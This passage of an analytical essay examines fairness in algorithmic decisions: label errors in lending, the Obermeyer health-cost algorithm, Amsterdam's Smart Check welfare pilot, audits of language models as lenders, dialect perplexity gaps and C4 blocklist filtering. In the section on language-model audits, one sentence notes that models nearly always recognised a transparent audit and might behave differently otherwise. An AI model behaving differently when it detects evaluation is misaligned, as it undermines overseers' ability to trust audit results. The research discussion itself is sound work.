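The score passes because the auditor compares it with the faulty records. It fails equal opportunity with or without the errors, but the gap measured from the records is 30 percentage points, while the true gap is almost 39. To find the errors, the auditor would have to check a sample of recorded defaults against another source, such as borrowers' bank statements. About a quarter of B's recorded defaults would turn out to be false, and none of A's would.

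The lender's costs determine whether the errors change any decisions. With a cutoff of 70%, the lender would refuse B's low-rated applicants even if its records were correct. A lender that broke even at 50% would refuse them only because of the errors, since 52.5% of all low-rated applicants in the two groups actually repaid. The 100 borrowers also each have a false default on file, which other lenders may hold against them.

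### Predicting cost instead of illness

A label can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra help from nurses and doctors. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

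The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score was roughly calibrated as a prediction of cost. At the median score, Black patients had later costs of $5,147, compared with $4,995 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

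Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the difference, including obstacles to getting care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore tend to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient.

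To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real algorithm could be expected to achieve this, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a hospital can't know in advance.

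In a second experiment, which gives a more realistic estimate, the researchers trained three models in the same way but with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The highest-risk group in the chronic-conditions model accounted for a smaller share of all costs than the group in the total-cost model (12.1% compared with 16.5%) but a larger share of chronic conditions (14.8% compared with 10.5%).

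Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They kept the patients and features the same, so changing the label was enough to remove most of the disparity.

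The new label is also open to dispute. A doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records, so counting conditions may understate illness among people who get less care. The sickest patients may also not be the ones who would benefit most from the programme. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method for choosing the least biased of several labels, which its developers tested on 1,024 patients from the same health-cost problem. Such a method can compare only recorded outcomes.

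### Thin credit files

Even when a label is right, the features may predict it less accurately for some groups. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and half have a 35% chance. In one group, detailed credit files let a lender tell the two kinds of applicant apart. In the other, the files contain almost nothing, so the lender estimates everyone's chance at the group average of 65%. A lender with a cutoff of 70% would approve half of the first group and nobody in the second. With a cutoff of 60%, it would approve everyone in the second group, including many people who would default.

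*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) compares the accuracy of credit scores across groups, using the credit reports of 50 million Americans. It measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Among mortgage applicants, the AUC of VantageScore 3.0, a common credit score, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

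The researchers then tested whether the models or the data caused the gaps. If the models did, training a separate one for each group should help, as should giving more weight to minority applicants in the training data. They tried both methods, using several kinds of model and up to 219 features from credit reports, but the gaps hardly changed.

Differences in the contents of credit files explained about half of the gap in accuracy. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Most of the remaining gap was among people who had never defaulted. Adding data on payday loans didn't reduce this remaining gap, so Blattner and Nelson suggest that less stable incomes may make a first default harder to predict. In that case, longer credit histories alone wouldn't close the gap.

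They also estimated how equally precise scores would affect mortgage approvals. Banks lend more freely just before regulators examine their lending to local communities, and the model of a lender used this pattern to help estimate how risky marginal borrowers are. Equal precision would reduce the disparities in approval rates by up to half. This figure depends on the model's assumptions, such as normally distributed risk, and on estimates of applicants' race from their names and addresses. No lender could achieve this reduction just by changing its software.

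In *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025) argue that lending law should measure these differences in accuracy as well as gaps in approvals and interest rates. Like other critics of approval parity, they object that it allows a lender to use highly accurate scores to choose borrowers from one group and choose at random from another. They also point out that Congress wanted credit to be "equally available to all credit-worthy customers", and propose comparing approval rates among people who would repay, the fairness criterion called equal opportunity.

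Equal opportunity doesn't measure accuracy alone. According to the lender's records in the running example, the score has an AUC of 0.75 in both groups, yet the lender approves 90% of A's repayers and 60% of B's. Correcting the 100 false defaults lowers B's AUC to 0.69, so wrong labels can also hide a real difference in accuracy. An auditor who wants to know whether credit files are less informative about one group should report the AUC alongside equal opportunity and check the labels used to calculate both measures.

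*Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) acknowledges that better data can also widen the gap in approvals, as the lender's new score did in the running example. The proposal's legal prospects have also worsened, because it would rely on disparate-impact law, which the CFPB has since removed from its lending regulation.

### Loans that nobody made

An auditor who compares approval rates among people who would repay has to know whether refused applicants would have repaid. These missing outcomes can far outnumber the recorded ones. In the 2012 data from the online lender LendingClub used in *Hidden Tails* (2026), 8,644 of 53,367 loans defaulted, and another 337,277 applications were rejected. If nothing is known about whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 2% to 89%.

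Selective labels also occur outside lending. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and policing. A hospital, for example, learns test results only for patients whom a doctor chose to test.

Missing outcomes can make a fairness test inconclusive. If the lender in the running example had used its new rule from the beginning, it would know only that 720 approved applicants from A and 360 from B had repaid. Its approval rate among A's repayers could be anywhere from 78%, if all 200 refused applicants would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have. For B, the range is 37.5% to 100%. The ranges overlap, so the auditor couldn't tell which group the rule favoured. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what can be inferred from such incomplete data about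 the best possible trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

Lenders often estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. The simplest version trains a model on approved borrowers and applies it to the people refused. Kozodoi and colleagues explain that this can work if past decisions depended only on features in the data. But if loan officers also refused people because of court judgments missing from the data, those people will probably be riskier than approved borrowers who look the same in the data.

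Another method, parcelling, assumes that refused applicants default more often than approved ones with similar scores, and works only if the lender guesses the difference correctly. A third method gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble the people refused. That would be impossible under the lender's new rule, which approves no low-rated applicants.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proposes using estimated outcomes to test fairness, but the result then depends on the estimates. If an auditor assumed that 90% of refused applicants would have repaid, the same rate as for approved applicants, the approval rates among repayers would be 80% in group A and 40% in group B. If the auditor instead assumed that 40% of refused applicants would have repaid, those approval rates would be 90% and 60%.

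Kozodoi and colleagues checked reject inference against loans that a lender had approved at random. They found that reject inference had only "modest potential" to improve credit scores, and that trying too hard to remove the sampling bias made predictions less accurate. Correcting the evaluation of a score helped more. When they combined approved borrowers' outcomes with prior estimates of refused applicants' risk, and used the result to decide how many people to approve, profit rose by about 8%.

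A refused applicant's other debts can sometimes indicate whether they would have repaid the loan. Blattner and Nelson checked whether people who failed to get a mortgage fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. More than 90% of applicants had some other loan. Such defaults predict mortgage defaults among people who got a mortgage, but the researchers couldn't verify this for people who didn't, and a mortgage might itself strain a household's budget. The mortgage study's use of repeat applications has a similar limit, since it leaves out people whom every lender refused.

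The most direct solution is a lending experiment. In an article from Stanford's business school, Blattner suggests that lenders approve some people with relatively low scores and see who repays, as some financial technology companies already do. In the running example, the lender loses $300 on average on each loan to a low-rated applicant if 40% of them repay. Lending to 100 low-rated people from each group would therefore cost about $60,000, a quarter of the new rule's profit. The lender could then estimate each group's repayment rate to within about ten percentage points.

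Borrowers who default would bear some of the cost. Caro and colleagues also note that lending by coin toss violates rules that require lenders to assess an applicant's ability to repay, so an experiment would have to stay within those rules. An experiment also cannot correct bad records. The lender ran the most complete experiment possible when it approved everyone under its first policy, but it still recorded 100 repayments as defaults.

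### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare algorithm combined all of these problems. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), investigators can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced, but more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city hoped that the model would flag fewer people than caseworkers did and find a larger proportion of applications with errors.

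The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, along with likely proxies such as postal codes. When the model flagged an application, one employee checked the flag, another investigated if necessary and a third made the decision.

Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on about 3,400 past investigations, using "investigation-worthy" as the label. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies several weaknesses in these data. More than half of the cases had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation, so any prejudice among caseworkers could have affected the labels the model learned to predict.

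The city had to choose a definition of fairness too. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| What the auditor compares | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
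| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the last, which corresponds to predictive parity. Amsterdam chose the second measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It thought predictive parity focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

The false positive share is easy to explain to the public, but it can hide unequal treatment of people who have done nothing wrong. The figures in the table imply that 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants didn't merit investigation. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who didn't merit investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

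The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city compared these results with its caseworkers' record, which few agencies do, and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

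To correct the model, the city changed the weights of the training examples. Among cases labelled investigation-worthy, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases. For example, if 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants had the label, suitable weights would bring the labelled share to 50% in both groups. This removes the link between nationality and the label, but it can't identify which labels were wrong.

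After reweighting, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. But the gap between men and women remained, and the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew. So did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. Better information can reduce one gap without increasing another, as rent-payment records did for the lender, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

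The city then used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had but was no better at finding applications that merited investigation. In November 2023, the city official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

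Nobody has established why the disparities reversed. The model's cutoff was probably too low, because cases worth investigating were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. Raising the cutoff would have reduced the number of flags but might not have corrected the disparities. Chance may also have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated men and women alike. City employees judged which flags were wrong, so their biases could also have affected the result.

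The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, marks Smart Check as out of use. The entry still includes the claim, based on tests from before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### Better data, a different target or no system?

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The most useful improvement would have been to have several trained reviewers independently judge each application in a random sample. This would have shown how common errors were, how often reviewers disagreed, and which cases the model missed. The earlier test couldn't fully identify missed cases because experts had re-examined only the applications that the model flagged. Reviewing paperwork this way needn't involve home visits, though it would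 miss errors that only an investigation could reveal.

A different target might also have helped, but Amsterdam had only its staff's judgments about who deserved investigation. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, by contrast, already had diagnoses and test results that were closer to what its programme was meant to address. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, suggested instead finding people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

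In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory group that includes welfare recipients, told the city to stop the experiment, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. If caseworkers flag 7% of applicants and 3% commit fraud, at least four in seven of those flagged have not committed fraud, although some may have made other errors. Better labels could reduce the number of needless investigations, but they wouldn't answer the council's objection that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights.

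Stopping was the right decision even without the disparities, because in the pilot the model subjected more people to scrutiny and was no better at choosing them. But the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. A random sample with independent reviews would be just as useful for checking the caseworkers.

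## What group fairness needs and a text corpus lacks

Definitions of group fairness compare how a system treats different groups. Most require a population, a group for each person, a decision and an outcome, though approval parity and conditional parity don't require the outcome. Amsterdam knew who had applied for welfare, which groups the applicants belonged to and whom the model had flagged, and it had a disputed record of who merited investigation. A pretraining corpus has no ready equivalent of any of these four things.

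### A loan table and a web page

| What the auditor needs | The loan table | A web page in a corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 2,000 applicants to one lender | No defined set of people |
| Group | One for each applicant | The author's, a mentioned person's, or the dialect's |
| Decision | Approve or refuse | At most, whether a filter keeps the page |
| Outcome | Repaid or defaulted | None |

Suppose a web page contains a male journalist's profile of a female surgeon, written in standard American English, and reader comments in African American English. An auditor would place the page with men if grouping by author, with women if grouping by subject, and in two groups at once if grouping by dialect.

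Researchers have used all these kinds of group. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) groups one set of online comments by the religions they mention. A comment attacking Muslims counts under Islam, whoever wrote it, and a comment that mentions three religions belongs to three groups. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) groups texts by author instead. It tests eight reward models, which score a language model's answers during the training that follows pretraining. The researchers gave each model 2,000 scientific abstracts from each of eight disciplines and required the same average score for every discipline, a version of approval parity. All eight models failed, with significant differences between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines in each model.

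That verdict depends on Song and colleagues' assumption that expert authors in every discipline write equally good abstracts. They assumed this because nobody had recorded how good each abstract was, and the scores can't show whether it is true. The assumption resembles the "we're all equal" assumption about loan applicants.

### The argument that no general-purpose model can be fair

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues from several separate premises that a general-purpose language model can't meet even one of the rigorous definitions of fairness that researchers developed for lending and similar decisions.

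A lender can delete a column of sensitive data, but nobody can remove sensitive traits from text, because they run all through ordinary writing. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence explaining that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and replacing it with "a country" removes the hint that Alice went to Brazil and spoke the language. Models can also guess an author's age, location and sex from Reddit posts that don't state them. This rules out unawareness, the definition of fairness that requires a model not to use sensitive traits. But unawareness was already a weak definition for loans, so losing it matters less than it may seem.

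A second premise concerns the people who produce content. Fairness for a search engine can mean giving similar websites similar exposure. A language model asked how coffee beans are roasted may answer from what it learned from many websites without sending the reader to any of them. Such an answer meets this definition of fairness trivially, because no site gets any exposure.

The most important thing a corpus lacks is a target population. A court can check a risk score against the defendants in its own county, but a language model's training text doesn't describe any such set of people, and people may use the model anywhere. Group fairness depends on who is being judged. The lender's rule in the running example approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B. In another town, where 80% of both groups had high ratings, the same rule would satisfy approval parity. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021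 result by Lechner and co-authors that no nontrivial model can be fair across all populations.

Different uses also have conflicting requirements. A lender should usually ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know a patient's sex or whether she is pregnant, and someone drafting an email about harassment at work may need the model to consider the part gender played. Removing information about sex from the model would help with lending but harm the other two uses. Individual and counterfactual fairness have the same problem, since each use would need its own measure of similarity or causal model.

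Combining fair systems can produce an unfair one. Suppose two screening models each approve half of the men and half of the women who apply for a job, and the employer hires only applicants whom both models approve. If the models approve the same men but entirely different women, the employer hires half of the men and none of the women. Developers often combine models, for example by having a chatbot write the instructions for an image generator.

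Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop these claims mathematically and that a formal result would depend on its assumptions. By contrast, the theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues prove that particular definitions of fairness conflict under stated conditions. The two results that Anthis and colleagues borrow show that nobody can guarantee fairness for every population or every combination of models. A model could still be fair for the populations and combinations that occur in practice. Some of the other obstacles are practical, such as the number of traits and uses to check, and testing that takes fewer resources could reduce them.

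### Fixing one task

The best reply is to judge fairness for a specific use of the model rather than for the model in general. When someone uses a language model to decide which of a known set of applicants get loans, the population, the groups and the decision are as clear as they are for any other scoring system. Anthis and colleagues accept that a language model can do such a job and recommend evaluating specific uses, but they point out that most people don't use one this way.

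Xian and colleagues show that the standard definitions can even be enforced in this setting. Their method has three steps:

1. Describe a person to the language model and ask how likely each combination of group and outcome is, such as being Black and earning more than $50,000.
2. Correct these probabilities using examples with known groups and outcomes.
3. Train a small classifier on the corrected probabilities, with a limit on how far it may violate approval parity, equalized odds or a related definition.

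They tried this on five tasks, including predicting income, reoffending in the COMPAS data, and occupations from short biographies. The method generally gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the uncorrected predictions. It doesn't need access to a model's internals, so a company could apply it to a commercial model.

The experiments also bear on unawareness. The model's answers identified a person's sex from the biographies with 99.6% accuracy, averaged over the two sexes, but identified race from the COMPAS records with only 66% accuracy. Anthis and colleagues are therefore right about biographies, which are full of pronouns, but a short list of facts can reveal much less.

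Testing can also take fewer queries than the impossibility argument suggests. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) use the difference in AUC to compare how well a model ranks texts about different groups. Their method chooses the texts that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty about that difference. On a deliberately biased detector of hateful comments, it estimated the difference to within 0.02 after 144 queries, while ordinary sampling needed 5,956. But the auditor still needs a group and a correct label for every text. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that auditors can check a language model for equalized odds only if they know the true labels.

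### Audits of language models that make decisions

Several recent audits have tested language models as lenders. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) gave real mortgage applications to four small open models and changed only whether the property was in a mostly white or a mostly minority census tract. Three of the four models rejected the minority-tract versions significantly more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points. Instructions to avoid bias didn't reliably narrow the gap and sometimes widened it.

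By contrast, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no significant differences when they changed only the applicant's name in requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models and made 36 planned comparisons, correcting for that number. The test could detect bias, because it picked up artificial gaps the researchers had planted. Being listed first helped a candidate by as much as any demographic gap they measured.

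The two studies don't contradict each other. They used different models and changed different things, and a model can ignore names while penalizing neighbourhoods, as in redlining. The credit audit in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) is designed to compare Black and white names among applicants with similar credit scores, a form of conditional parity. It also controls for location, so it would not measure a penalty for living in a minority neighbourhood. The null result also calls for caution because the models nearly always recognized a transparent audit, and they may behave differently when they don't identify a prompt as an audit.

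An auditor can extend this approach well beyond lending. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write everyday scenarios with two possible actions, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The same model then played 20 invented people from each group, and the researchers compared how often each group chose each action. They tested 804 pairings of an activity with race, gender or political ideology, and kept 506 cases with a significant gap.

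The researchers searched for gaps and allowed up to three new attempts when a scenario showed none, so this figure doesn't measure how common bias is. Chance alone could have produced at most about 150 cases, so most of the gaps are probably real differences in how the model plays these characters. Those differences aren't necessarily unfair. Approval parity makes sense for loans because people want them, but it's unclear why characters from every group should call a nurse equally often.

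All these audits judge a particular use of a model, and the result can depend on which use the auditor picks. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, asked one model to write about Christian and Muslim men and women at work, and measured how often it used stereotyped words. The rate was above 5% for all four groups when the model continued a story, and below 5% for all four when it wrote a personnel memo.

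The corpus was the same in both cases. It also stays the same when Xian and colleagues' small classifier makes an unfair set of predictions fairer, just as the lender's records stayed the same when the lender changed its rule. To trace a gap in loan decisions to the corpus, a researcher would have to train models on different corpora, keep everything else constant and compare them on the same applications. Xian and colleagues say it is unclear whether reducing the social biases that models absorb in pretraining would improve group fairness in a particular task.

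### Equal prediction loss

Two definitions can be partly adapted to text without choosing a task like lending. The first adaptation treats prediction itself as the task. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts each one from those before it. The token that actually comes next serves as the label. If the model gave that token a probability of P, its loss is −ln P, which is 0.69 for a probability of 1/2 and 1.39 for a probability of 1/4. The average loss over a text of n tokens is

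L = −(1/n) × Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens)

Perplexity, a common way to report this, is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Equal prediction loss requires the average L to be the same for text from every group, much as equalized odds requires equal error rates.

*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) proposes this as a definition of fairness and applies it to parties' manifestos and speeches. Across ten models, text from social-democratic parties was easier to predict than text from nationalist and far-right parties. Perplexities before and after instruction tuning (the training that teaches a model to follow requests) had a correlation of 0.99, which suggests that the gaps arise in pretraining.

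Dialects are closer to the groups that lending law protects. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine models that had only been pretrained the same 1,200 problems in standard American English and African American English. Every model had a higher loss on the African American English versions, by 0.56 on average, so the models gave a typical token in those versions about 57% of the probability they gave one in the standard versions.

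### What a gap in loss can and can't show

Loss per token can be badly misleading when compared across languages. Suppose a model splits an English sentence into 20 tokens with an average loss of 3, and its Khmer translation into 100 tokens with an average loss of 1. The total loss is higher for the Khmer sentence (100, against 60 for the English), but the loss per token makes the model seem better at predicting Khmer. A model with little Khmer in its vocabulary splits the text into tiny pieces, many of which are easy to guess. In one of Yang's datasets, perplexity per token was 76% lower for Khmer translations than for the English originals, so an auditor who relied on this figure alone would wrongly conclude that the models favour Khmer speakers.

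*Apples to Apples?* (2026) compared 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages using translations of the same texts. With the loss averaged over tokens, characters or bytes, the ranking of languages closely followed how many of those units each language used. Only the total loss on sentences with the same meaning showed no significant link with length. A fair comparison therefore requires translations or paraphrases, which most pages in a web crawl don't have.

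This objection does not account for the dialect gap. In the dataset with the Khmer translations, the African American English versions typically contain slightly more tokens than the standard ones, and each token is harder to predict, so the total loss is higher too.

A correctly measured gap may have a cause other than too little of a dialect in the corpus. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, may suit one group's writing better. Yang tested this by making models read the problems one character at a time, and the gaps in accuracy remained. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) reports that a tokenizer designed to treat languages more equally can make perplexity more uniform, but perplexity depends on the tokenizer, so this doesn't show that the models learned the languages more equally. Some text is also inherently less predictable. A model will have a lower loss on text from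 a party that repeats its slogans than on text from a party whose writing is more varied, however much of each the corpus contains.

A higher loss also doesn't necessarily mean worse service. Deleting 15% of the characters from Yang's standard problems doubled perplexity but lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, while switching to African American English raised perplexity by 65% and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. But *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that Singaporean English had the largest rise in perplexity and the largest fall in accuracy among the dialects it covered. A gap in loss is a reason to test how well the model serves speakers of a dialect, which requires giving it a task.

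Just as a lender can satisfy equal opportunity by refusing good applicants from group A, a developer could equalize a model's losses across dialects by making it worse at standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses a test that avoids this problem. After a passage in either African American English or standard English, the model should assign a higher probability to a continuation in the same dialect than to one in the other. Making the model worse at standard English wouldn't help it pass in both cases.

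### Swapping identity words

The other adaptation draws on counterfactual fairness. A developer swaps words that indicate a group, such as "he" and "she", throughout a corpus. *It's All in the Name* (2019) describes an early version that used 124 pairs of gendered words, so that "the woman cleaned the kitchen" produced "the man cleaned the kitchen".

*FairLangProc* (2025), a software package, offers two versions of the swap, one that keeps the original sentence alongside the new one and one that discards it. If a corpus has 90 sentences about women cleaning kitchens and 10 about men, keeping the originals gives 100 of each, while discarding them gives 10 about women and 90 about men, which only reverses the imbalance.

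Swapping can also make true sentences false. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of "she has hot flashes because of menopause" becoming "he has hot flashes because of menopause". A swap can also turn Queen Elizabeth into a king in a historical passage. *Counter-GAP* (2023) treats such swaps as invalid. In the sentence about Alice, replacing "Portugal" with "Norway" keeps the sentence grammatical but removes the reason her trip was easy.

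*Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) found errors in 22 of 500 automatically gender-swapped sentences, or 4.4%. Most were mismatched pronouns, such as "she" for a male baseball pitcher. That error rate may be tolerable in a small dataset, but it would produce 44 million errors in a billion swapped sentences.

Even a perfect swap wouldn't establish counterfactual fairness. Under Kusner and colleagues' definition, everything that group membership affects can change with it, whereas swapping changes only the identity words. Song and colleagues make a similar objection to swapping words in users' requests, and add that a model can pass by not using the trait, which is only unawareness. In the car insurance example, the prediction based only on a car's colour would pass a swap test, since changing the driver's recorded race wouldn't change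 the colour, but it isn't counterfactually fair.

Swapping is therefore better seen as a way to weaken particular associations in text, such as the one between women and kitchens. Weakening these associations in a corpus may or may not improve the behaviour of a model trained on it.

### What regulators ask of corpora

In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Ho and Wang (2025) accept that nobody can specify fair outcomes for every use of a general-purpose model. They propose regulating the process instead. Providers would study how their development choices affect fairness and disclose whom their models serve, or at least release enough information for outsiders to do this research.

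The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to general-purpose models. Since August 2025, Annex XI has required providers to document where their training data came from and how they selected and cleaned it. Where applicable, they must also describe their methods for detecting identifiable biases. They give this documentation to the authorities on request and needn't publish it. These duties are much weaker than those in Article 10 because they don't require providers to correct the biases they find. Annex XI also doesn't specify a fairness definition or limit how biased a corpus may be.

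China does set a numerical limit. In February 2024, its national cybersecurity standards committee issued security requirements for generative AI services. A provider must assess a source of training data before collecting it, and should not use the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The categories of such content come from China's rules for online content and include incitement to ethnic hatred, incitement to discrimination against groups or regions, and many kinds of political and sexual material. The requirements became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. As a recommended standard, it isn't binding in itself.

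The Chinese limit is easy to apply to a corpus because it requires only a decision about whether each text is harmful, not a population, an outcome or a group for each author. For the same reason, it can't detect a difference between groups. A website would pass if 4% of its pages incited hatred of a single minority, but fail if 6% contained unrelated illegal material.

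## Filters that remove text, audited as decisions

A pretraining filter keeps or discards each document, so an auditor can treat it much like a lender's rule for approving loans. The population is the crawled documents that reach the filter, and human judgments of which documents are harmful can take the place of repayment records. If the auditor groups the documents, for example by dialect, approval parity requires the filter to keep the same share of each group's documents, while equal opportunity requires this only for the harmless ones.

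Some filters use a score and a threshold. In an experiment on removing dangerous knowledge from a corpus, Anthropic scored every document for harmfulness and discarded those above a cutoff. It could adjust the cutoff to trade safety against usefulness.

### Three kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which discards any text that contains a listed word. C4, a corpus of web pages from April 2019, was filtered with a list first used to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs, and the filter ignores context, so it can remove medical advice along with pornography.

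A toxicity classifier is a model trained on comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. It can respond to context, but it also learns its labellers' mistakes. The classifiers built for Dolma, an open corpus, were trained on a public collection of online comments, and *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reused those classifiers.

A quality classifier learns to distinguish ordinary web pages from text that developers consider good. For GPT-3, the good examples came from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) describes a newer method, in which a large language model rates sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A much smaller model then learns to copy the ratings, because running the large one on a whole crawl would cost too much.

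### What the C4 blocklist removed

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without its blocklist and compared the two versions. They couldn't tell who had written the pages and thought it unethical to guess, so they used a classifier to estimate the dialect of each page.

| Most likely dialect | Removed by the blocklist | Kept | Ratio to the highest share kept |
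|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 58% | 0.62 |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 68% | 0.72 |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 93.8% | 1 |
| Other | 7.2% | 92.8% | 0.99 |

The last column is the adverse impact ratio. The four-fifths rule covers hiring, not web pages, but the calculation makes sense here because each rate is calculated over all the documents that reached the blocklist. Two of the groups have ratios well below the rule's 0.8 threshold.

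A low ratio doesn't show that the removals were mistakes. In a sample of 100,000 discarded documents, only 31% belonged to clusters that were largely sexual, while other clusters concerned medicine, law or politics. The list was more likely to filter out mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of race or ethnicity. The researchers read some of the removed documents and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. The list therefore removed much harmless text, although most of the documents in this small check were the kind it was meant to catch.

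The dialect labels are also unreliable. For *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English to read C4 texts that the same classifier had assigned to the dialect. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% removal rate for African American English is therefore too high if the blocklist removes such lists more often than ordinary writing, and too low if it removes them less often. Lenders have a similar problem when they guess applicants' race from surnames and addresses.

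### Removal rates for named people

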